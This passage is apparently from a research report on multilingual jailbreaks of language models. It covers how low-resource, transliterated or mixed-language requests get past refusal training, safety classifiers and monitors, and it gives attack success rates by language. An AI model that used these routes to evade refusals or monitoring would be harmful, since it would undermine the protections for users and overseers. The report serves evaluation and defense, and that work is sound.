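The same training helped low-resource languages much less, although each language had the same amount of data. Training in a single low-resource language did not help even in that language. The reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, was part of the reason. It picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% of the time in low-resource ones, no better than chance.

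These rates leave out irrelevant answers, which made up most of the answers in low-resource languages. Only 25% of the base model's answers in those languages were relevant, and 28% after supervised training. Multiplying each rate by the share of relevant answers gives a rough estimate of the share of all requests that drew a harmful answer. In low-resource languages, that share was about 20% both before and after supervised training, 18% after reinforcement learning, and 21% for Meta's chat model. By that measure, only the team's own reinforcement learning made the model safer in those languages, and only slightly.

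Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining, in which the model was trained on too little text in these languages for safety training to build on. Their direct test gives this explanation only weak support. When they repeated the supervised training on a version of Llama 2 trained on extra multilingual text, the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups of languages, so the gap between them did not close.

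Newer models with broader pretraining respond better to retraining. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* used about 2,900 examples per language to teach refusal to versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction other developers had removed. Training in Latvian alone cut the share of harmful Latvian requests that the 8-billion-parameter model answered from 54% to 8%. But Latvian has far more text than Kamba, so this does not show that the method would work in the languages where Shen and colleagues failed.

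The benefit of multilingual training data depended on model size. After English-only training, attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model still succeeded 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, while training in all 12 languages cut both rates below 1.5%. On the smaller model, English-only training did slightly better on average than training in all 12 languages (2.5% against 3.5%). But the English-only small model often replied in the wrong language, so some of its safety came from replies that were less useful to people who wanted an answer in their own language. For the large model, the multilingual set also had twelve times as many examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more languages from that of more data.

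Other repairs change the model directly. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe methods that edit the small share of weights most involved in safety, copy safety-related layers from one model into another, or adjust the components that produce harmful answers in a particular language. They report lower attack success rates with little loss of general ability. They also warn about copying refusals from a stronger model. When one team trained open models on the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini without filtering out ambiguous ones, jailbreaks succeeded up to 16.6 points more often.

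### A classifier trained on 13 languages

Developers can also leave the chat model unchanged and put a classifier in front of it to block harmful text. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025), of the AI security company Repello AI, tested how few languages such a classifier needs to be trained on. They started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on 100 languages, translated the same set of requests into all 100, and sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly XLM-R represented them. They then trained the classifier on one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in total, using about 30,000 labelled examples machine-translated from English.

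The classifier's F1 score combines the share of harmful texts it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. Across six safety datasets, the larger version averaged 86.3 in English and 84.8 in 11 low-resource languages it was not trained on. Scores in those 11 languages ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese. In a separate test, a classifier trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese.

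Recognizing harmful requests seems to transfer between languages much more easily than refusing them. This fits the *Minionese* finding that models often encode that a request is harmful without acting on that information. A classifier also has an easier task, since it only has to choose between two labels.

However, the scores overstate how well the classifier works, because HarmBench, like XSafety, contains only harmful requests, so flagging everything would score 100. JailbreakBench's list of behaviours has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, so flagging everything there would score 66.7. CREST scored 78.1 on that list in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai, which is barely better than flagging everything.

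The tests in other languages were machine-translated, like the training data. On culturally specific content, the larger version of CREST scored 81.8 on a dataset from India and 56.8 on a second dataset. The 11 low-resource languages tested are only an eighth of the 87 that CREST was not trained on, so the claim that it covers 100 languages goes well beyond the evidence.

### Whether a repair removes the weak point or moves it

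If a search finds that a model is weakest in Polish and the developer retrains it on Polish refusals, the worst-language rate can fall only to the rate in the next-worst language, unless the training also helps there. The study of 12 European languages includes this experiment. Its small model, with the refusal direction removed, was weakest in Polish, and the researchers retrained it on one language at a time, using the same amount of data for each.

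| Training language | Success rate in that language afterwards | Weakest language afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Polish, 79.0% |
| Polish | 3.4% | Latvian, 19.6% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | English, 35.0% |
| French | 1.1% | Italian, 13.4% |
| English | 0.9% | Latvian, 6.2% |

Training on Polish, the weakest language at the start, almost eliminated the failure in Polish and reduced it everywhere else, but left Latvian as the new weak point. Training on English worked better, leaving a failure rate less than a third as high in whichever language was then worst. A developer who finds a weak language should therefore test the repair in all the others, and may do better to train in a language the model knows well. The experiment covers one small model whose refusals had been artificially removed, so a model with a single weak language might respond differently.

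This table also understates the remaining danger, because the researchers tested the retrained models on requests of the same kind and did not search again for new attacks. The second search by Samvelyan and colleagues shows how much that can matter, although it was only in English and varied the kind of harm and the style of attack. They first ran their search 15 times against Llama 2 7B and collected 1,500 successful or near-successful attacks. A larger model wrote refusals for 1,200 of them, which the team used to train Llama 2 7B, and they kept the other 300 for testing.

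| Test of Llama 2 7B | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-back attacks | 92% | 0.3% |
| PAIR, a different automated attack | 14% | 0% |
| New search against the retrained model | 92% | 39% |

After retraining, about one of the 300 held-back attacks still worked, but the search had built those attacks to beat the old model. When the search started again and could adapt to the retrained model, it filled 39% of its grid with working attacks. The retraining helped, but the test on held-back attacks greatly exaggerated its effect. The model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. The team expected further rounds of attack and retraining to help more, but one round is not enough to tell whether the 39% would keep falling or level off.

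Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, made the alternation part of the training itself. Their system, DuoGuard, trains a safety classifier against a generator, a language model that rewrites labelled examples in a chosen language. The generator learns to write texts that the classifier mislabels, the classifier trains on those mistakes, and the cycle repeats. In mathematical terms, the two play a game:

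$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim p_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *θ* is the classifier, *φ* is the generator, *x̃* is a generated text, and *y* is its correct label. The first term is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The second term penalizes the generator for straying too far from how it wrote before training, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The paper proves that, for a suitable *β*, the process converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

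The theorem's guarantee is limited. At the equilibrium, the classifier does as well as it can against this generator, which the penalty keeps close to ordinary text, but a real attacker has no such restriction. The proof also assumes that both players can adopt any strategy, which real models of limited size cannot do. And the generator gains whenever the classifier disagrees with the label, even if the rewriting has made the label wrong. The same flaw leads a search to collect a judge's mistakes, and the team filters the generated data to reduce this problem.

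In its developers' own tests in English, French, German and Spanish, DuoGuard beat larger classifiers by about 10% on average. Bansal and Mishra later tested it on the mixed-language requests of Yoo and colleagues, where it scored an F1 of 53, compared with 92 for their own classifier, CREST. Because they had an interest in the result and the two classifiers learned from different data, the gap is weak evidence about two-player training. But it shows that a classifier trained to resist one kind of attack can remain weak against another that its training didn't cover.

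## What a found worst case says about untested languages

Suppose a search settles on Basque, and new requests and a native speaker confirm that the model complies with 12% of harmful requests there. This shows that the model fails at least this often in some language. It does not rule out a worse language, however long the search ran. Estimating the rate in an untested language, such as Lao, requires a method for predicting it from results in other languages, and evidence that the method works.

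Even the claim about Basque depends on a proper retest. Nguyen and colleagues tested three open models with attacks that translate requests into low-resource languages. One judge, a classifier, rated 50% to 80% of the attacks successful, while another, built on Qwen3, rated 0% to 6% successful. The researchers note that only independent labels for individual answers could show which judge was wrong. A developer who retested with new requests but the same judge would have stayed just as confident in that judge's figure, whichever it was.

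### Why finding nothing worse is weak evidence

Suppose that a model is weak in 2% of the languages it can use. A tester draws 50 of these languages at random and tests each one well enough to notice any weakness. The chance that all 50 draws miss the weak languages is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

The tester would therefore miss every weak language more than a third of the time. They would need to test 149 languages to get this chance below 5%. If the test detects only 85% of the weak languages it reaches, the chance of finding none in 50 draws rises to 42%.

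Testing a random sample of languages can put an upper limit on how many are weak, but it can't rule out the single weak language an attacker needs. If a model can use 300 languages and none of 50 chosen at random is weak, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 15 of the 300 are.

If a tester measures 60 random languages out of 300, the chance that a randomly chosen 61st is worse than all of them is 1 in 61. But the worst of the 300 is equally likely to be any of them, so there is an 80% chance that it is among the 240 the tester skipped. The result is reassuring about a typical speaker of an untested language, but not about an attacker, who can search for the worst one.

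Testing more languages can reveal a worse one. Neuwinger and colleagues collected data on 60 languages and built training data for 44 of them. On Gemma-4-31B, the worst of the 44 was Estonian, at 7.6%. Adding the other 16 raised the worst rate to 10.3%, in Basque. On Qwen3.5-27B, the worst rate rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. On Llama-3.3-70B and three Apertus models, none of the 16 was worse than the worst of the 44. Finding a worse language on two models out of six is about what we would expect, since the 16 should include the worst of the 60 languages 27% of the time.

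The calculations above assume random draws, but a guided search picks languages where earlier answers or the tester's own beliefs suggest a weakness. If weak languages resemble each other, the search may find the worst one much faster than random draws would, but if the worst one looks nothing like the others, the search may never try it. The chance that a guided search misses a weak language could therefore be higher or lower than 36%.

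Testers also choose languages for practical reasons, such as whether they can translate into them. Wang and colleagues tested refusal in 14 languages and found it weakest in Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* added three more and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied more often in two of them, Bashkir and Tajik, than in Yoruba. The study had to use Google's cloud service for translation because a free translation library does not cover Bashkir or Tajik. A tester who relied on the free library would have missed both languages.

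### What would make a failed search informative

A failed search is more reassuring the more likely it was to find a weakness if one existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that some language is much worse than Basque. If the search would have found such a language 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower that chance to about 9%. If it would have found one only 20% of the time, the chance should fall only to about 44%.

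The search space limits how high this figure can be. A search over 300 languages in their usual scripts cannot find that a model complies in Korean written in Latin letters, as Aya did in tests by Ifebi and colleagues.

The budget determines how small a weakness the search can detect. Ten requests in a language will produce at least one success 89% of the time if the true success rate is 20%, but only 26% of the time if it is 3%.

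Testers can estimate how many weaknesses a search misses by planting some and counting how many it finds. Software engineers test their own checks this way. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a study of AI agents that build programs for checking mathematical solvers, the researchers planted 61 defects of six kinds. Their automatic checks stopped all 44 defects of two kinds but let through 14 of the other 17, including all seven planted tests that could never fail. The repaired checks stopped all 14.

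To test a language search, a developer could take several copies of a model, train each one to comply with harmful requests in one secretly chosen language, and give the copies to the search team. If the search finds all of 20 planted weaknesses, the developer can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of weaknesses of that kind. Weaknesses that appear in plain translation are easy to find, so some of the planted ones should appear only in one script or one mixture of languages. The team should also search some unaltered copies, because a search that reports a weakness in every copy would find all the planted ones too. None of the searches described so far included such a test.

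Repeating a search also helps, but only under a condition that guided searches can break. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) proves a limit on how long a weak region can survive repeated testing and repair. If round *t* has at least a chance *q* of finding and fixing the region, whatever happened before, then

$$P(\text{region survives } n \text{ rounds}) \le \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - q_t) \le \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{n} q_t\right)$$

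If every round has a 5% chance of finding the region, it remains unfound after 60 rounds at most 5% of the time. But suppose the search concentrates more and more on languages already found to be weak, so that this chance halves each round, from 5% to 2.5% and so on. The chances then add up to only 10%, and the region can remain unfound about 90% of the time however many rounds follow. If the search never visits the region, the chance is zero and the formula gives no guarantee. A developer can avoid this by reserving part of every round for languages chosen at random from the whole list.

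### Extrapolating a maximum

A tester who can't search everything could try to estimate how much worse the worst case would be in a larger sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) did this for requests, using Claude models from 2024. A company may test a thousand requests before release and then receive billions, so it needs to know about failures too rare to appear in the test.

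The researchers first had a model write many requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They then measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer contains the harmful content. Even a request that is almost always refused has a probability above zero, and a simple count of successes would lose that information.

The forecast uses only the ten requests with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions *Q* eventually follows a simple curve:

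$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-k}$$

The constants *C* and *k* come from fitting a line to the ten highest values. The left side shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one test request in 100 has a probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The left side has then fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the pattern continues, the top request in 10,000 has a probability of 4.6%, and the top one in 100,000 has a probability of 13%. A developer who saw no request above 1% in the test would still expect a much worse one after release.

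Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution. These results are useful for rare events, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim.

The method works when the test requests and the later ones are independent draws from the same source, which Jones and colleagues explicitly assume. They note that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model. A guided search over languages also breaks the assumption. If the search finds a weakness in Swahili and then tries many variations on it, the ten highest scores may all be Swahili requests. The fitted curve would then forecast how bad the next thousand Swahili variations will be, but it would provide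 no information about Lao.

Sampling ordinary messages doesn't solve the problem either. If one message in 100,000 is in Bashkir, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none, in which case the top ten will all come from other languages. The curve can forecast rare requests similar to those already near the top, but it may not hold for a language in which refusal works quite differently.

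A tester could satisfy the assumption by drawing languages at random and treating each language's success rate as one observation. But the ten highest of 60 languages are a sixth of the sample, which is too many to count as an extreme tail. The highest measured rates would also be partly due to luck, as in the example of the twenty equally safe languages, and fitting to them would carry that luck into the forecast. The gain would be small too, since 300 languages are only five times as many as 60. Random sampling is still worthwhile, mainly because it lets the tester estimate how many languages are weak.

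Forecasting could help more within a search, by guiding how the tester divides the budget. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between two models for writing attacks, one cheap and one expensive. Their forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice, and 79% when the difference was large. A tester could use the same method to decide which of two languages should get another 1,000 requests, provided the requests in each language come from one fixed procedure.

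### Predicting a language left out of the data

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* contains the strongest direct test of prediction, based on an audit of 1.9 million answers in ten languages. The researchers fitted their equation to nine of the languages and predicted which answers in the tenth would be safe, repeating this until they had left out each language once.

In that equation, the chance of a safe answer depends on how safe the model is, both in general (*θ*) and in the particular language (*δ*), minus how hard the request is to refuse. That difficulty has a general part (*β*) and two parts specific to the language (*γ* and *τ*). For a language with no data, the fit cannot estimate *δ*, *γ* or *τ*. If we set them to zero, what remains for model *j* and request *i* is

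$$P(\text{safe}) \approx \sigma\big(a_i\,(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

The prediction therefore uses only the model's general safety and the request's general difficulty. Consistent with this, removing *τ* from the equation did not change the score for missing languages.

The equation's predictions for the missing language had an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.875. This means that if we pick one safe and one unsafe answer at random from that language, the equation gives the safe one the higher chance of being safe about 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores for individual languages ranged from 0.765 to 0.910. Predictions based only on each model's average safety rate scored 0.701, so knowing which requests are difficult helped considerably.

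Methods that relied on past results in the same language scored exactly 0.5 because they had no such results to use. The comparison left out a simple baseline that would probably do much better, which is how often the same request produced an unsafe answer in other languages. Another part of the test suggests that this baseline might be strong. When the researchers held out a whole family of models instead of a language, a table of how often other models refused each request in each language scored 0.863, against 0.834 for the full equation.

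A good AUC does not give a failure rate. A model could comply with 5% of requests in one untested language and 20% in another, yet have the same AUC in both if it complies with the hardest requests first in each. The equation also provides no basis for giving two untested languages different values of *γ*, *δ* or *τ*, so it predicts the same rate for Lao as for Bashkir. A tester can therefore use it to choose which requests to try in a new language, but not to choose the language.

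Ten languages are also too few to show that the method works in general. Deng and colleagues chose them to cover three levels of resources, and even in a random sample, ten good results would be compatible with the method failing in up to 26% of all languages. English, Italian and Bengali are Indo-European, and each of the other seven belongs to a different family. If predictions went wrong in Swahili, nobody could tell from these data whether the cause was Swahili itself, its family or its amount of training text. All ten have more training data than Bashkir or Twi.

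A more useful test would be to leave out each of 50 or more languages in turn, predict its success rate with a margin of error, and count how often the true rate falls within that margin.

### Resources, family and script

Predicting a rate for an untested language requires some feature of that language that correlates with weak refusal. The amount of training text is the obvious candidate, and it predicts well in some comparisons. The study of Bashkir and Tajik sorted its languages into the classes of Joshi and colleagues, where class 5 has the most resources.

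| Language | Resource class | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% |

Compliance rises with each step down in class. Tajik and Bashkir, which are in the same class, have similar rates even though Tajik has about eight times as many speakers. However, these results cover only five languages and one model.

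Other tests don't fit this pattern. Swahili was far weaker than the rest of its tier in the tests by Ifebi and colleagues, but in *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks for African languages, it had consistently low jailbreak rates across models and the most stable results. *TukaBench* did find weaker safety in languages with fewer resources, but mainly among those written in Latin letters, and Amharic, which has its own script, was an exception. The models in the 2026 audit that failed most often in English, a language with abundant resources, are also exceptions.

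Language family is another candidate, since Migone found that the risk was concentrated in a few families. The results from Neuwinger and colleagues allow a rough check. The table compares the success rate for each of four languages outside their training list with that of a close, better-resourced relative, shown in brackets.

| Language (relative) | Olmo-3.1-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B | Apertus-70B |
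|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian (Croatian) | 13.3% (14.4%) | 2.5% (2.2%) | 3.7% (4.5%) | 19.2% (21.5%) |
| Urdu (Hindi) | 24.0% (18.5%) | 9.6% (5.6%) | 4.2% (4.0%) | 11.3% (10.3%) |
| Nepali (Hindi) | 17.3% (18.5%) | 15.7% (5.6%) | 3.2% (4.0%) | 11.0% (10.3%) |
| Belarusian (Russian) | 19.2% (5.7%) | 2.9% (4.4%) | 5.1% (3.4%) | 14.2% (8.2%) |

Croatian predicts Bosnian to within about two points on all four models, even though the rates vary greatly between models. Speakers of the two languages understand each other easily, so this is the most favourable case. Hindi predicts Nepali well on three models but badly on Llama, where Nepali is the second-worst of all 60 languages. On Olmo, Russian's rate suggested 5.7% for Belarusian, but the actual rate was 19.2%. Ukrainian, at 17.9%, would have been a much better guide, but a tester cannot reliably know in advance which related language to use.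 The errors also matter more than the accurate predictions in a search for the worst case, because the largest errors here were underestimates.

The transliteration results showed that script has a strong effect when an attacker changes it, but there is less evidence that a language's ordinary script predicts its safety. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) studied how well general abilities carry over from one language to another. Structural features such as word order helped to predict this even for whole groups of languages left out of the data, while a method that used only scripts did little better than chance. That is encouraging for prediction, but the study did not measure refusal, and a model's grammatical ability could easily carry over to a language without its refusal behavior. Safety tests often include too few languages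 to separate the effect of script from that of resources. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), for example, the only language with a non-Latin script was Amharic, which was also in the lowest resource tier.

Measurements inside the model may predict compliance in an untested language better than any property of the language does. The study of Bashkir and Tajik also scored how clearly harmful and harmless requests separate inside Qwen2.5-14B. The scores were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. Ranking the languages by compliance gives almost the reverse order. Computing the score still requires translated requests, but it needs no answers and no judge, so a tester could do it for hundreds of languages with little computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, Wang and colleagues measured a clearer separation in Yoruba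 than in German, although the model complied far more often in Yoruba.

These regularities are good enough to decide what to test next. If testers try Nepali because of a prediction and the model turns out to be safe there, they have wasted a few hundred queries. But if a developer wrongly skips Nepali because Hindi looked safe, one of the model's weakest languages stays open to attack.

### Coverage tiers

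Developers cannot test every language in depth, so they have to decide how to spread their testing. The Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers in July 2026. A small set of priority languages would get full evaluations, a further set would get basic ones, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety standard and some targeted research. Developers would choose the priority languages by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to cause harm, and the variety of language families and scripts.

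For jailbreaks and other adversarial testing, the Forum wants a lower threshold for including a language, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary customers use. This is sound, because tiers based mainly on number of speakers would put the least effort into the languages an attacker is most likely to choose. But the brief does not give a number of languages for any tier or define the minimum standard, so a company could follow it with 20 languages or with 200.

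One way to apply the advice would be to run deep tests with native speakers according to the tiers, and a shallow adversarial screen in every language the model can read. At 30 requests each, 300 languages would take 9,000 queries, which a developer could easily run. Finding people to check the results is harder, so the speakers' time should go to the languages the screen flags and a random sample of the rest. The Forum also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because the product may include filters that hide a weakness in the model or have weaknesses of their own.

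### Three ways to word a safety claim

After testing, a developer must tell regulators, customers or its own managers what the results show. Suppose it tested 60 languages and the worst, Basque, had a confirmed rate of 12%.

| Form of the claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to tested languages | "In these 60 languages, in their usual scripts, the model complied with 12% of test requests or fewer." | The test results |
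| Based on the found worst case | "Some languages may fail more often than 12%. The product would still be acceptably safe at 30%." | A confirmed worst case and an argument about the harm at higher rates |
| Backed by blocking or monitoring | "The product blocks or checks messages outside the 60 languages." | Tests of the blocking or monitoring itself |

Limiting a safety claim to the tested languages resembles how engineers argue for the safety of self-driving cars. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers specify the conditions in which an automated function should work and argue for its safety only there. A car might be approved for motorways in dry weather. Unlike bad weather, though, an attacker can deliberately choose an untested language, so a claim about tested languages may be accurate and still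 leave out the main risk.

Such a claim can also stop being true when the model changes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, state the conditions under which it stops holding, including the model version. Neuwinger and colleagues found that the average success rate outside English fell from 10.1% to 1.9% between two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. The worst-language rate fell only from 17.8% to 15.5%, and the rate in Yoruba rose from 9.6% to 15.5%. A claim about Yoruba based on the older version would have been wrong for the newer one, even though the newer one was much safer on average.

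Safety in a language may disappear when the developer trains a model that knows the language better, because some harmless answers come from poor language ability rather than refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% were real refusals, while in 51.5% the model sidestepped the request because of the language or failed to write a usable answer.

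If the worst rate found in a search is 12%, the true worst rate across all languages is at least 12%. Calling 12% "the model's worst rate" wrongly suggests an upper limit. Developers should instead assume that a worse language exists and consider whether the product would still be safe enough. This approach can work for a harm that is limited in scale, such as rude text, where a rate of 30% in a rarely used language might be tolerable. It is much less convincing for help with a biological weapon, where a single good answer could be too many. In that case, the developer has to show either that the model lacks the knowledge in every language or that something else blocks the answer.

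Blocking or monitoring is the only one of the three options that does anything about untested languages, but it requires the developer to trust a second system. A simple filter that allows 60 languages has to identify each message's language, which is unclear when the message is mostly English with a few Zulu words, or is Hindi written in Latin letters. Blocking also denies service to ordinary speakers of every language outside the list, who are often already the worst served.

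Monitoring keeps the service open, but monitors also work less well in some languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* tested guard models, which check what an AI agent is about to do, on matching cases in different languages. One guard, Nemotron Nano 9B, had its catch rate for dangerous cases fall by 3.8 percentage points in high-resource languages and 5.5 in low-resource ones. Several others blocked more harmless cases, by up to 5 points in Amharic. These shifts are much smaller than the differences in refusal between English and Bashkir, which is some support for monitoring. But the study's lowest-resource tier contained Swahili and Amharic, both of which have far more text than Bashkir.

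Claims of wide language coverage deserve the same caution. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), developers report that one guard model covers 17 languages and another covers 119, and much of the data behind such models is machine-translated English. CREST's developers likewise claimed that it covers 100 languages, but they tested it in far fewer.

A model and its monitor may also fail in the same languages. Suppose a model complies with half of harmful requests in an untested language. If the monitor catches 90% of the harmful responses, as it might in English, 5% of harmful requests would succeed. If the same shortage of data that weakened the model means the monitor catches only 60%, then 20% would succeed. The developer can't assume the monitor works as well as it does in English, so a safety claim that relies on monitoring needs a separate search for the monitor's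 worst language, and ideally for the language in which the model and monitor do worst together. That search will be incomplete too, but an attacker would have to find a language in which both fail.
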